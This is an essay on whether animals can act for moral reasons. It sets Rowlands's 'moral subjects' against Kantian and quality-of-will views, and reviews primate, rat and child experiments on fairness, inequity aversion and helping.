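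If only humans have normative self-government, we should expect some explanation of how they came to have it. Korsgaard credits Darwin with trying to provide one, but she is not satisfied with accounts like his, which begin with social feelings. Her own suggestion, which she calls speculation, draws on Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud. According to Mihailov (2015), in *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*, both thought guilt comes from aggression that people turn on themselves when they cannot turn it on others. Korsgaard combines this idea with the dominance hierarchies of social animals. A low-ranking animal often leaves food or a mate to a high-ranking one without any fight or threat, as if it recognised the other's authority. She thinks a well-trained dog likewise obeys its owner because it recognises a relationship in which it is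 supposed to obey, not because it is afraid. She suggests that our ancestors began to become rational when they started to dominate themselves by holding back their instincts, which made them more aware of those instincts and eventually able to ask whether to follow them.

Mihailov doubts that dominance involves anything like authority. Subordinate animals seem to obey out of fear of punishment. Young male monkeys and apes learn to keep away from females because adult males punish them severely once or twice, and subordinates often do what they like as soon as the dominant male is out of sight. Mihailov does not reject the idea that humans came to internalise some kind of authority, but he thinks their unusual ability to collaborate is a more promising place to look for its origin. Even if he is right about dominance, we can still accept Korsgaard's description of normative self-government,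 just as we can know what money is without knowing how it began.

### Persons and wantons

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a similar contrast in a 1971 essay on free will. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is stronger, because someone who has one wants a particular desire to be the one that makes her act. Frankfurt called a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and he thought animals and young children are wantons.

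His example involves two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants not to act on the craving, and when he does, he feels defeated by it. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires he should act on, though he may have a conflicting desire, such as a wish to save his money, and he may be clever about getting the drug cheaply.

Frankfurt was describing what it takes to be a person, and he pointed out that second-order volitions need not be moral. An ambitious politician who wishes pity would stop interfering with his career has a second-order volition, so he is not a wanton, but he isn't judging his motives morally. Caring which desire moves you is therefore not enough for moral motivation. Whether it is necessary is harder to decide. Frankfurt's wanton addict is unattractive partly because of what he wants, and we might think differently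 about a wanton whose strongest desires were to comfort people and keep them from harm.

### Emotions that track moral facts

Rowlands argues that a creature that can't reflect on its motives could still act for moral reasons. He starts with human emotions. Suppose Smith is indignant because he believes that Jones snubbed him. His indignation is misplaced if Jones didn't snub him, or if she did but was entitled to because he was insufferable the last time they met. So it is appropriate only if a moral claim is true, that Jones was wrong to snub him. Rowlands calls an emotion "morally laden" if it is appropriate only when a moral claim is true. He adds that the one who feels it doesn't need to be able to think or understand the claim.

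Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, reconstructs the argument that Rowlands builds on this idea. In a slightly simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. A being is a moral subject if moral considerations at least sometimes move it to act.
2. Moral considerations can move a being through morally laden emotions.
3. An emotion is morally laden if it is appropriate only when some moral claim is true.
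4. A being can have such an emotion without being able to judge that the claim is true.
5. Some animals can have morally laden emotions and act on them.
6. Therefore, some animals can be moral subjects.

One of Rowlands's main examples is a dog that dragged its unconscious companion off a highway in Chile. The companion's danger was a bad feature of the situation. If the dog was distressed by that danger and acted because of its distress, it was responding to a real reason to help. It did not have to think "This is bad" to do so. Rowlands also requires the response to come from a reliable mechanism, so a dog that felt the right thing once by luck would not qualify.

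Rowlands concludes only that animals *can* be moral subjects. He leaves it to scientists to find out which animals have these emotions, and a single rescue on a highway cannot show what the dog felt.

It also matters what the emotion is about. A dog upset by a companion's whining may be upset in the way that a loud alarm upsets it. In that case, whether the dog's reaction is appropriate does not depend on whether the companion's suffering is bad. For the third step to apply, the dog's distress must be about the other dog. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues that even emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's feeling, can meet this requirement, because an animal that shares another's suffering and directs its feeling at that suffering has access to the fact that the suffering is bad. This makes the fifth step more plausible for many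 species, but only where there is evidence that the feeling has the right object.

Rowlands can deny that moral subjects are responsible because he separates what moves someone to act from whether that person deserves praise or blame for it. He imagines that his wife has secretly hypnotised him so that whenever she says "Rosebud" he has an irresistible desire to mop the floor. The desire moves him to mop, but he deserves no credit for the clean floor. Most philosophers would accept this about mopping but deny that moral motives can be separated from responsibility so easily, because they think a motive is moral only if the creature that has it can control it.

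### From scrutiny to control

The reasoning behind this denial starts from the claim that a being that can scrutinise its motives has control over them. Because it has control, it makes sense to say that it ought to follow some motives and resist others, since nobody ought to do what they can't do. Moral motives are precisely the ones we ought to follow if they are good, or resist if they are bad. So a being that cannot scrutinise its motives has no moral motives. Rowlands finds this reasoning in Aristotle as well as in Kant, because Aristotle held that a virtuous person knows her act is virtuous and chooses it for that reason.

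To test the first link, Rowlands describes a man called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. Myshkin hates to see people suffer and is delighted when they are happy, so he spends his life helping them. But he cannot ask himself whether he is feeling or doing the right thing. A second man, Marlow, constantly examines his own motives. Suppose Marlow considers each situation Myshkin faces and concludes, correctly, that Myshkin's feelings and actions are right. Then there are good reasons for what Myshkin does, even though he doesn't know them.

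A Kantian may object that Myshkin gets things right only by accident. So Rowlands adds that Myshkin's feelings come from an unconscious process that picks out the morally important features of each situation as reliably as Marlow does. Rowlands compares him to someone with an extreme form of blindsight, a condition in which brain damage takes away a person's experience of seeing but leaves some ability to locate objects. As far as this man can tell, he sees nothing. But when someone throws a ball at him, his eyes and visual cortex give him a hunch about where it is, and he catches it. Rowlands thinks it would be strange to deny that the man is seeing, since he is using his eyes to find out where things are. He likewise thinks Myshkin is responding to moral reasons, although it doesn't feel to Myshkin as it does to Marlow.

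The remaining objection is that Myshkin has no control. Rowlands describes the picture that makes it tempting, in which Myshkin is "a bobbing cork on a sea of motivations" while Marlow floats above the sea and decides which motives to act on. But Marlow's decisions about his motives have causes too. If he became a guard in a brutal prison, he might come to judge cruelty acceptable without noticing how the place had affected him. Rowlands points to psychologists who think circumstances influence people's moral assessments in this way far more than people realise.

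His main argument doesn't depend on this psychology. If Myshkin is at the mercy of his motives, then Marlow is at the mercy of his assessments of his motives, because something leads him to assess them one way rather than another. Marlow could scrutinise those assessments too, but the same problem would arise for the results, and so on without end. Rowlands uses the phrase "miracle of the meta" for the mistake of recognising that desires and emotions can control us but supposing that thoughts about them cannot.

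Marlow, unlike Myshkin, can also explain his conduct by giving reasons for it. Some philosophers, following Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, think that only those who take part in the practice of giving reasons can have reasons. Rowlands replies that a practice consists of actions, and that which action someone performs depends partly on the intention behind it. Since an intention already has content, the practice cannot be what makes content, or reasons, possible. The reasons people give also don't always match the ones that moved them, and a similar doubt arises about language models.

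### What a Kantian can reply

The regress shows that scrutiny isn't sufficient for control, but not that it is unnecessary. A steering wheel doesn't give a driver control on sheet ice, but drivers still need one. Rowlands recognizes this gap and argues directly only against sufficiency, though he says that the way sufficiency fails strongly suggests that scrutiny isn't necessary either. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality: Control Without Reflective Self-Awareness*, agrees that scrutiny doesn't produce control by itself, but thinks that people may still need it to be responsible. She also turns the regress against Rowlands, who thinks Marlow is responsible because he understands what he is doing. If Marlow cannot help assessing his motives as he does, it is unclear why understanding them should make him responsible.

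Schrynemakers's own solution is that humans and animals share a basic power to make choices that nothing forces on them. Much of this choosing is unconscious, as when someone picks her exact path home without thinking. The dog in Chile could have given up sooner or waited longer before running into the traffic, so Schrynemakers thinks it had some control and acted morally if it acted out of concern. People are responsible because they can also choose consciously among their reasons. But this solution requires a kind of causation that starts with an agent and that earlier events don't fully determine, which many philosophers find harder to accept than anything in Rowlands.

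A better reply for the Kantian is to give up the idea that reflection puts Marlow beyond the influence of causes. When the man in Kant's example concludes that he shouldn't make a false promise, his conclusion has causes. But if the cause is that the promise would deceive the lender, and he would have concluded otherwise had he been able to repay the money, then he is no more at the mercy of his conclusion than someone who adds seven and five and gets twelve. On this reply, control is the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza describe, exercised through a person's judgement. There is no regress, because he doesn't have to examine every judgement before he can trust it, as long as he can examine it when he has reason to doubt it.

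Rowlands could answer that Myshkin's unconscious process responds to reasons too. But he stipulated that this process is as reliable as Marlow's thinking, and real sympathy is much less reliable. For example, people tend to feel more for cute animals, which Simoneau-Gilbert mentions as one of empathy's known biases. If Myshkin's sympathy had this bias, he would keep neglecting ugly animals unless something happened to change his feelings. Marlow could notice the pattern, decide that it was unfair and try to correct it. This advantage of reflection is a good reason to expect more of Marlow and to hold him responsible when he doesn't try.

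This is not a good reason to deny that Myshkin's motives are moral when he does help. Korsgaard can still say that Myshkin never acts because he thinks he ought to, which is true by the description of the case. But she needs a further argument that a moral motive must take this form. According to Mihailov, she holds that what makes an act required must also be what moves the person to do it. If someone's pain makes it right to help her, Myshkin meets this condition, because her pain is what moves him. A Kantian has to say that the pain does not make helping required until a principle gives it that authority. Anyone who doesn't already accept Kant's theory of morality is likely to find this the least convincing part of the account.

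Sorell is sceptical about animal morality, but he avoids this difficulty by setting a weaker requirement for moral action. In his exchange with Rowlands for IAI, he said that acting for the right reasons doesn't require describing one's act in moral terms. Rowlands replied that some animals can act for such reasons.

### Quality of will

If Rowlands has shown that animals can act for moral reasons, he may also have shown, without wanting to, that they can be responsible for what they do. On one influential theory, which develops Strawson's ideas about goodwill and ill will, a person is responsible for an action when it expresses the quality of her will. Goodwill here means concern for what is morally important. Nomy Arpaly, whose version of the theory Delon discusses, argues that this concern doesn't require much reflection, or even the belief that one is doing the right thing.

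The standard example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning society, so he thinks that he is helping to steal someone's property and that he ought to turn Jim in. He is torn, but he helps Jim anyway. On Arpaly's view he deserves praise, because he is moved by the fact that Jim is a friend and a person, which is also what makes helping him right. The case is awkward for Korsgaard, because Huck does ask whether he should help, gets the wrong answer, and would have acted worse if he had governed himself by it. The philosopher Zoë Johnson King disagrees with Arpaly. She thinks that Huck does the right thing by accident, because he doesn't understand how the facts that move him make his action right.

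Arpaly's theory is a problem for Rowlands. An animal that he calls a moral subject responds to what makes an action right, such as a companion's distress, without having to believe that the action is right. This looks very much like Huck's concern for Jim. If that concern is enough to make Huck praiseworthy, the animal seems to be praiseworthy too, and therefore responsible. Delon presents this as a dilemma. On the liberal horn, some animals act for moral reasons and are responsible for what they do, so they are moral agents after all. On the conservative horn, they are not responsible, but only because their motives fall short of real moral concern, so calling them moral subjects doesn't mean much.

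Arpaly herself thinks that a dog's mind cannot keep track of things like respect for persons or even friendship, so the dog cannot respond to moral reasons, though it may come close. Other philosophers accept that some animals can respond to moral reasons. Asia Ferrin argues that empathy is enough for acting on moral reasons, and that many animals have it. She would say that Grace, an elephant who repeatedly tried to lift a dying matriarch from another family back to her feet, was acting for the right reasons.

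People who praise Grace seldom ask whether other animals deserve blame. Orcas sometimes torment baby seals, and chimpanzees sometimes kill infants of their own species. If helping expresses goodwill, it is hard to explain why these attacks could never express ill will. Rowlands can't explain the difference by saying that blame requires an ability to do otherwise and praise doesn't, because he denies that moral evaluation depends on control.

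Delon admits that the dilemma depends on the quality-of-will theory, which Rowlands need not accept. Rowlands can say that responsibility requires a further kind of understanding, which Huck has to some degree and the elephant lacks. His best evidence for separating motives from responsibility is a 1993 case in England in which two ten-year-old boys abducted, tortured and killed a small child. Rowlands thinks the boys were too young to be morally responsible, but that it would be absurd to deny their motives were evil. Delon replies that an English court convicted them, and that the quality-of-will theory explains why many people feel they deserved some blame. He also thinks adults have a special reason to judge children's motives that doesn't apply to wolves, since judging them is part of how adults bring children up to be responsible.

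The reply weakens the example but doesn't fully answer it. A conviction shows what the law required, which may not be what the boys morally deserved. Judging children's motives helps to educate them, but that doesn't explain why the judgements seem true. Delon is right that Rowlands needs to explain why moral understanding matters so much for responsibility when it matters so little for acting on moral reasons.

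### Degrees and kinds of responsibility

Delon looks for a way to accept the liberal horn of the dilemma without holding wolves accountable as we do people. One possibility is that responsibility comes in degrees. If an elephant responds to only a few moral reasons, and only in simple situations, it may deserve very little praise for helping or blame for failing to help. Delon thinks this is plausible in theory but hard to keep to in practice. People already blame small children and addicts more than they should. They might also treat animals worse if they saw them as wrongdoers, especially coyotes and wolves, which many farmers already regard as a nuisance.

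A more promising possibility is that there are different kinds of responsibility. Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. An action is attributable to someone when it reflects well or badly on her, for instance by showing bravery or callousness. She is accountable for it when others can demand that she answer for it, which presupposes that she can understand the demand. Watson did not think that animals' actions were even attributable to them. Delon disagrees. He thinks animals have what attributability requires if Rowlands is right about their emotions. A dog's rescue might then show its courage, even though nobody could sensibly call the dog to account for failing to attempt one. By the end of his paper, Delon was inclined to accept such distinctions, which he had initially suspected were ad hoc.

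Delon's solution leaves him closer to Rowlands than the dilemma suggests. Both say that animals can have motives that are open to moral appraisal, and that people shouldn't hold them accountable. Delon considers this a kind of responsibility, and Rowlands doesn't. The practical difference is small, although Delon's version fits better with a theory on which goodwill always counts for something. Delon also mentions the more cautious view that animals respond to the norms of their groups but that these norms aren't moral.

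Simoneau-Gilbert objects to the idea of a single threshold that divides moral agents from everyone else. She distinguishes two abilities involved in moral agency, the epistemic ability to recognise morally relevant facts and self-control. Each can be more emotional or more intellectual. Someone might feel at once that a joke has hurt a colleague but struggle to explain why it was unkind. Another person might explain it perfectly and still be unable to resist telling the joke. Neither is simply more of a moral agent than the other, so there is no single scale on which to set a threshold.

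According to Hooley, Rowlands's degrees of moral agency are degrees of understanding alone. Simoneau-Gilbert also separates moral agency from responsibility, so she can call an animal a moral agent without first showing that it deserves praise or blame. Part of her disagreement with Rowlands is therefore about terminology, since he would call some of her moral agents moral subjects. But she also goes further than he does, arguing that animals form relationships in which they come to expect others not to hurt them on purpose, that their anger expresses this expectation, and that people might be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible.

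Abilities come in degrees, but that doesn't rule out every threshold. People learn to drive safely little by little, but a country still has to decide who gets a licence. Similarly, we may need to decide who is responsible enough to punish, even if there is no natural line. Gradualism does count against the stronger view that a creature below the threshold has no moral agency at all. The ability to ask Korsgaard's question, "should I?", also seems to come in degrees, though it may look like something a creature either has or lacks. A child may be able to ask whether she should take her brother's toy long before she can ask whether her anger at him is fair.

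### Habitual kindness

Much human kindness involves no reflection. A man on a crowded bus sees a woman on crutches and gives her his seat while still thinking about his shopping. He doesn't ask whether he should or consider his motives. Most people would say he did something kind and give him a little credit for it. If moral action required reflection at the time, they would be wrong, and much of what we admire in good people would have no moral value.

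Kantians can avoid this result by requiring only the ability to reflect. Musschenga (2015) accepts Rowlands's category of moral subjects. In *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, he uses the ability to reflect to explain why people are responsible for their habits and animals are not. He thinks both can interrupt their habits, but only people can do so deliberately. If the woman on crutches told the man that she preferred to stand and disliked it when strangers made a fuss, he could think about what she said and behave differently next time. If he took no notice, she could reasonably resent it.

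This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't help the Kantian explain why the man's motive was moral, because he didn't use his ability to reflect when he stood up. If concern for the woman moved him, it did so in much the same way as concern for its companion may have moved the dog in Chile. It is hard to see how an ability he didn't use could make his concern a different kind of motive. A Kantian might say that the man's habit goes back to an earlier decision to be considerate. Some habits do, but many people are considerate because their parents were, and their kindness doesn't seem any less moral for that.

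The example also tests Rowlands's view, because not every helpful habit expresses concern. Some people give up their seats automatically. If the man would have stood up just as readily for someone who plainly didn't need the seat, then her need didn't move him, and his action was at most good manners. A habit counts as kindness in Rowlands's sense only if it remains sensitive to what other people need.

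A woman with dementia who can no longer examine her motives may still take another patient's hand when he cries, and let go when he calms down. Most people who knew her would call this kindness, but they wouldn't blame her if she pushed him away.

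## Whether morality grew out of cooperation, and what experiments on animals and children show

Rowlands left it to scientists to find out which animals are ever moved by moral considerations. Two of the best-known scientific accounts trace morality to cooperation. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that other primates already have much of what morality requires, including empathy, reciprocity and some sense of fairness. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the decisive changes came later, when early humans began to make commitments to each other and then to live under norms that covered their whole group. The two accounts make different predictions about apes and young children, so experiments can help decide between them.

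### De Waal's building blocks

De Waal started from observations of chimpanzees. In one, two males who had chased each other, screaming, were resting in a tree. Ten minutes later one held out a hand, and within seconds they hugged, kissed and climbed down to groom each other. In *Natural normativity* (2014), de Waal reports that about thirty species of primate make up after fights, and that there is evidence of it in hyenas, dolphins, wolves and goats. Animals do this mostly with partners who are valuable to them. Researchers made pairs of monkeys more valuable to each other by getting them to cooperate, and the monkeys became more willing to reconcile.

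In his 2003 Princeton lectures, *Morality and the Social Instincts* (2005), de Waal argued for continuity between humans and other primates. The lectures became a book, and Times Higher Education's review of it, *Animal instincts set us on the moral path*, lists sympathy, gratitude, revenge, consolation and fairness among the building blocks of morality that he found in our nearest relatives.

De Waal also argued that animals behave normatively, meaning that they keep to a standard and correct departures from it. A spider, for example, repairs a torn web until it works again. He thought primates treat their relationships in a similar way, by reconciling after fights and protesting when they get less than a partner. High-ranking male chimpanzees also break up fights between others without favoring their friends. Some monkeys break up fights too, and when researchers temporarily removed the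 pigtailed macaques that did so from a group, grooming and play declined.

The comparison with a spider makes the claim easy to accept but also rather weak, since a thermostat corrects departures from a standard too. De Waal admitted as much, writing that animals may judge behaviour only as successful or unsuccessful, not as right or wrong, and that nobody knows whether they ever feel that they ought to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) quotes a passage in which he was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being, because there is little evidence that animals judge actions that don't affect them. He claimed that the motives on which human morality depends are much older than humans, but not that chimpanzees are moral agents.

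The biologists van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) propose that "ought-thoughts", which they regard as a minimal form of morality, first emerged when animals began to care for their young. If they are right, the sense of obligation is far older than either de Waal or Tomasello supposed. But it is hard to see how anyone could distinguish a mother bird that feels she ought to feed her chicks from one that simply wants to.

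### Tomasello's two steps

Tomasello starts from the fact that social animals need their companions, at the very least for protection against predators, so they benefit from caring what happens to those companions. He therefore expects apes to have some sympathy for their friends, but he thinks they lack the ability to do something *together*. When male chimpanzees surround a monkey, each blocks the escape route that gives him the best chance of catching it. Whoever catches it would eat the whole carcass if he could, and he shares it only because the others grab at it and he might lose the meat if he tried to fight them all off.

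According to Tomasello (2018), in *Precís of a natural history of human morality*, this changed about 400,000 years ago, probably with *Homo heidelbergensis*. Early humans began to get most of their food by foraging with partners. Anyone who hunted badly or hogged the spoils found no partners and went hungry. Suppose two people hunt antelope, one chasing and one spearing. Both know what each job requires, whoever does it. They also know that they could swap jobs and that neither could succeed alone. Tomasello thinks this shared understanding led people to see their partners as equally deserving of the meat.

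Before setting out, the hunters could make a joint commitment, in which each pledged to do his part and accepted that whoever let the other down deserved blame. If the spearer then wandered off, he would join his partner in condemning himself, which Tomasello takes to be the origin of guilt. At this stage morality held only between partners. A second change came about 150,000 years ago, when groups grew larger and competed with each other. People now had to cooperate with members of their own culture whom they had never met, so they came to rely on and enforce shared customs. Norms began to seem like facts about right and wrong, not just agreements between two people. Anyone who broke a norm had to justify doing so in terms the group accepted, for instance by explaining that she had neglected her duties in order to save a child.

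Tomasello uses Korsgaard's phrase to describe the end of this process, when people govern themselves by norms. His account is therefore a rival to her speculation about dominance, and it starts from collaboration, where Mihailov suggested looking.

However, explaining why early humans would have shared meat does not explain why they thought in moral terms. *Naturalizing Tomasello's history of morality* (2018) questions whether Tomasello's arguments support the claim that our ancestors would have developed notions like respect, desert and commitment. Two hunters who need each other have good reason to split a carcass evenly, but they could regard the split as a sensible bargain without thinking that the other *deserves* half. Tomasello's fullest answer is in *The moral psychology of obligation* (2019), where he argues that collaborators form a "we" that regulates each of them, and that obligation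 is the pressure this "we" exerts. This describes what obligation feels like quite well, but it is less clear that it explains why a hunter who could gain by cheating would feel the pressure at all, unless partners were good at detecting people who lacked it.

Tomasello's story is also about events that left few traces, and Antony criticized Kumar and Campbell for the same reason. Tomasello says he does not rely on details of the fossil record. Much of his evidence comes from comparing children with living apes.

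De Waal and Tomasello both expect apes to care about some of their companions. They differ mainly over fairness and norms. If de Waal is right, apes and other cooperative animals should object to unequal treatment, at least when they are the ones treated worse. If Tomasello is right, apes should not divide rewards fairly, hold partners to commitments or enforce rules on behalf of the group. Children should do these things, first with individual partners and later for the group as a whole. Each man helped run several of the experiments that follow, and the results usually fit his own account.

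### Cucumber and grape

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and de Waal published an experiment with five capuchin monkeys. Two monkeys sat side by side, and an experimenter gave each in turn a small rock, which the monkey could hand back for food. When both received cucumber, they nearly always went along with it. In the unequal condition one monkey got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, and the other still got cucumber for the same task. The monkeys given cucumber now refused to hand back the rock or to eat the cucumber in roughly half of the trials, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. They refused even more often when the partner got the grape without doing anything. The researchers concluded that the monkeys had inequity aversion, a negative response to receiving less than another for the same effort. (People also sometimes object to receiving *more* than another, which is a further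 form of inequity aversion.)

The monkeys may simply be disappointed to see a grape and get cucumber, whoever gets the grape. Brosnan and de Waal tested this by putting the grape in an empty cage next door. The monkeys refused more often then too, though no other monkey was getting a better deal. The effect appeared only in females.

Another objection is that a monkey that wanted equality would eat the cucumber, since refusing it makes the inequality worse by leaving the monkey with nothing while its partner keeps the grape. This objection is weaker than it looks. People also quit in anger when they learn that a colleague earns more, and they aren't trying to equalise the pay. A protest can express a grievance, or get better treatment next time, without improving matters now.

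De Waal also responded to the disappointment explanation. In a later study he co-wrote, capuchins reacted little when better food was merely visible, and refused only when a partner ate it. He also pointed out that animals react to unequal food only when they have to work for it, as we should expect if the reaction evolved to protect cooperation.

By 2021 there were 17 studies of inequity aversion in capuchins alone. In *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, Schweinfurth and Call found that the results depended on the task. When monkeys got food without doing anything for it, none of the five datasets showed inequity aversion. When they exchanged tokens for food, as in the original experiment, five datasets showed it and five didn't. When one monkey pulled a bar or drawer to choose what both would get, four out of five did. The typical study had only eight animals. Some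 laboratories also tended to find inequity aversion each time while others tended not to, perhaps because their monkeys lived under different conditions or their researchers had different expectations.

### Pooling the experiments

Small experiments with conflicting results are a good reason to combine the original data. In 2024 Ritov, Völter and colleagues, in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, did this for tasks in which an animal accepts or rejects what it is offered. They asked for the data from 30 publications and obtained 23 sets, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They then ran three comparisons:

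| What they compared | Estimated change in the odds of refusing, all species | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| A partner was treated better, against all other conditions | about 1.3 times as high | Yes (p = 0.09) |
| Better food was on show, whoever got it, against no better food on show | about 1.7 times as high | Less easily (p = 0.03) |
| Better food went to a partner, against better food that was only on show | no change | Yes (p = 0.99) |

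The argument depends mostly on the last comparison. If animals resent a partner's good fortune, they should refuse more often when the partner gets the grape than when an experimenter just holds one up, but they didn't. Ritov and colleagues also found no effect of unequal treatment when they looked only at species that earlier studies had reported to be inequity averse, or only at chimpanzees or capuchins. Experiments with equivalent procedures have found such an effect in people.

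The meta-analysis is much better evidence than any single study in it, but it does not show that animals are indifferent to inequality. Even in the last comparison, the data are compatible with anything from odds of refusal about a third lower when a partner benefits to odds about 40 per cent higher. The uncertainty is greater for capuchins, and the effect of disappointment was not statistically significant for them either. The researchers planned only the first comparison in advance and added the other two, which support the disappointment explanation, after the main analysis.

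The method also has limits. Ritov and colleagues left out tasks in which capuchins chose between equal and unequal rewards for themselves and a partner, which had given mostly positive results. They also excluded all studies of dogs, because those usually count how many times a dog obeys before it gives up. An animal that accepts cucumber from a stranger through a mesh may still mind when a companion in its own group takes more than its share.

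Ritov and colleagues could not get the data from seven studies, but this is less of a worry because only one of those studies had reported inequity aversion.

### Disappointed in the food or in the person

An animal that refuses worse food might be frustrated at not getting the better food, or disappointed in the person who could have provided it and didn't. In 2017 Jan Engelmann, Tomasello and two colleagues tested these explanations by having a machine hand out the food in some trials and a human in others. Chimpanzees always got the worse food, sometimes alone and sometimes with a partner who got the better food. They refused more often when a human was responsible, and the partner's presence made no difference. A later experiment with long-tailed macaques had similar results.

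This counts against inequity aversion in chimpanzees, but it may bring them closer to moral life. Strawson thought that resentment rests on a demand that other people show us a certain regard, and this demand need not involve comparing our treatment with anyone else's. Someone whose friend forgets her birthday can be hurt without checking whether he remembered other people's. If chimpanzees expect decent treatment from a particular person and object when they don't get it, their reaction resembles one part of resentment, though a person who resents an insult usually also thinks that the other had no right to act that way.

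Bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, may react differently. Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, tested six of them at Leipzig Zoo. In the first study, the bonobos exchanged plastic tubes for food with a human. Grapes were always in view, so the sight of better food couldn't explain a difference between conditions. The researchers combined their results with those of an earlier experiment of the same design, for a total of nine animals. The odds that a bonobo would complete the exchange were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got a grape. Refusals were still rare, at about one in twenty in the new trials.

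The second study repeated the experiment with the machine. The possible explanations predict different patterns:

- If the bonobos just wanted the better food, they should refuse equally often in all four conditions.
- If they were disappointed in the person, they should refuse more when a human handed out the food.
- If they objected to inequality, they should refuse more when a partner was there to benefit, whoever handed it out.

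The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave the better food to a partner. Disappointment in a person cannot explain this, because no person was handing out the food. Inequity aversion does not fully explain it either, because the bonobos did not refuse more often when a human favoured their partner. That is odd, since they did object in the first study, where a human also handed out the food. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation.

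The result also calls for caution because each bonobo met only the human or only the machine, so the crucial comparison is between two groups of three animals. In addition, the bonobos could have protested without losing anything by using a second device, which gave them the same poor food outside the unequal exchange, but they didn't use it significantly more when a partner was doing better. The study is a good reason to test more bonobos and to doubt that the disappointment explanation covers every species, but it isn't strong enough to outweigh the meta-analysis.

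### Sharing and bargaining

Fairness involves objecting when you get less and, less selfishly, giving up an advantage so that someone else gets an equal share. Economists study this willingness to share with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing. People in most cultures offer about half.

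In 2007 Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Tomasello gave chimpanzees a simplified version of the ultimatum game. The proposers mostly took the larger share and the responders accepted almost anything above zero, as players would if they cared only about getting the most food. De Waal objected that the procedure differed from the human game and that the chimpanzees may not have understood it. In 2013 he and his colleagues tried an easier version with two coloured tokens. One token stood for three slices of banana each, and the other for five slices for the proposer and one for the partner. The proposer had to pass a token to the partner, who could hand it to the experimenter or keep it, in which case neither got anything. Chimpanzee proposers chose the equal token more often when the partner could refuse, but preferred the token that gave them more when the partner had no say. Children between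 three and five behaved similarly.

De Waal took this as evidence that chimpanzees and humans share a tendency towards fair outcomes. But an animal that shares equally only when its partner can veto the deal is behaving as a clever egoist would. The experiment does show that chimpanzees can take a partner's power to refuse into account. Both points also apply to the children who played this game.

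Children share more equally when they have worked for the reward together. In *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, Vaish and Tomasello report that three- and four-year-olds who receive sweets or toys as a windfall say that they and others should share equally, but then keep more for themselves. Children don't reject a windfall division that favours them until they are seven or eight. After a joint task, however, three-year-olds are more likely to split the reward equally, even when one child could easily take it all. Working together also leads preschool children to reject inequality in their own favour. In 2011, Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and their colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and found that collaboration made the children share more equally but had no such effect on the chimpanzees.

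This fits Tomasello's account well, because he predicts that fairness appears first between partners who needed each other. De Waal could cite a 2010 experiment in which chimpanzees that got the better reward also sometimes refused it. That single result is weak evidence against the others, particularly as the pooled data show that even the more common objection, to getting less, has been hard to reproduce.

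### Hungry monkeys and wet rats

The best-known evidence that animals care about each other comes from cruel experiments. In 1964 Jules Masserman and his colleagues taught rhesus monkeys to pull a chain for food, then arranged for the chain to also give another monkey an electric shock. Most of the monkeys avoided the food that came with a shock, and one stopped pulling for twelve days. Researchers have reported similar behaviour in rats and pigeons.

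The monkeys clearly found something about the shocks unpleasant. It may have been only the screaming and thrashing, in which case they were protecting themselves. How much they gave up doesn't settle the matter, since an animal can give up a lot to escape a horrible noise. But if the other monkey's distress itself upset them, and they stopped because of it, they had what Rowlands would call a moral motive.

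In an experiment by Nobuya Sato and his colleagues (2015), rats learned to open a door to free a cagemate from a compartment of water, which rats dislike. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster. When a second door led to food, most rats freed their cagemate before they ate.

In 2014, Alan Silberberg and his colleagues objected that rats in earlier experiments may have freed cagemates from a narrow tube because they wanted company more than they wanted to help. Sato's team had a partial answer, because their rats were not quick to open the door when the cagemate was dry and calm. This suggests that the cagemate's distress mattered to the rats, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to end it for the cagemate's sake or for their own.

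Chimpanzees help in more varied ways. They remove snares, clean each other's wounds, adopt orphans and help companions across roads. De Waal was impressed by Jakie, a young chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, who watched his aunt try and fail to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. After she gave up, he got it down and set it upright in front of her, so that no water spilled. Jakie seems to have understood what his aunt wanted, and to have wanted her to have it. But someone who watches a colony for years will see many acts and remember the striking ones. Researchers also still dispute how often apes help others outside their own family.

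Experiments are therefore more useful here than stories. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Tomasello had an adult drop things out of reach or bump into a cupboard with his hands full. In *Origins of Human Altruism* (2008), Tomasello reports that 22 of 24 eighteen-month-olds helped at least once, although they had just met the man. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans also fetched things that someone they knew was reaching for, but they did not reliably help with the other problems. Because of their upbringing and their familiarity with the person, the result is better evidence of what chimpanzees can do than of what they usually do.

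With children, researchers have also tested why they help. When twenty-month-olds were rewarded for helping, they helped less once the rewards stopped, while those who had never been rewarded kept helping. Measurements of bodily arousal suggest that two-year-olds are also satisfied when somebody else does the helping, and so aren't after the credit. That result alone could be explained by a wish to end an upsetting scene, but children also respond to what has happened to a person, not just to her crying. Children under two show concern for a person after someone harms her, even when she shows no distress, and slightly older children show less concern for a person who cries over a trifle.

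Nobody has shown this much about the monkeys or the rats. If a monkey gave up food to spare a companion harm before the companion showed any sign of it, that would be far better evidence of concern than the original experiment.

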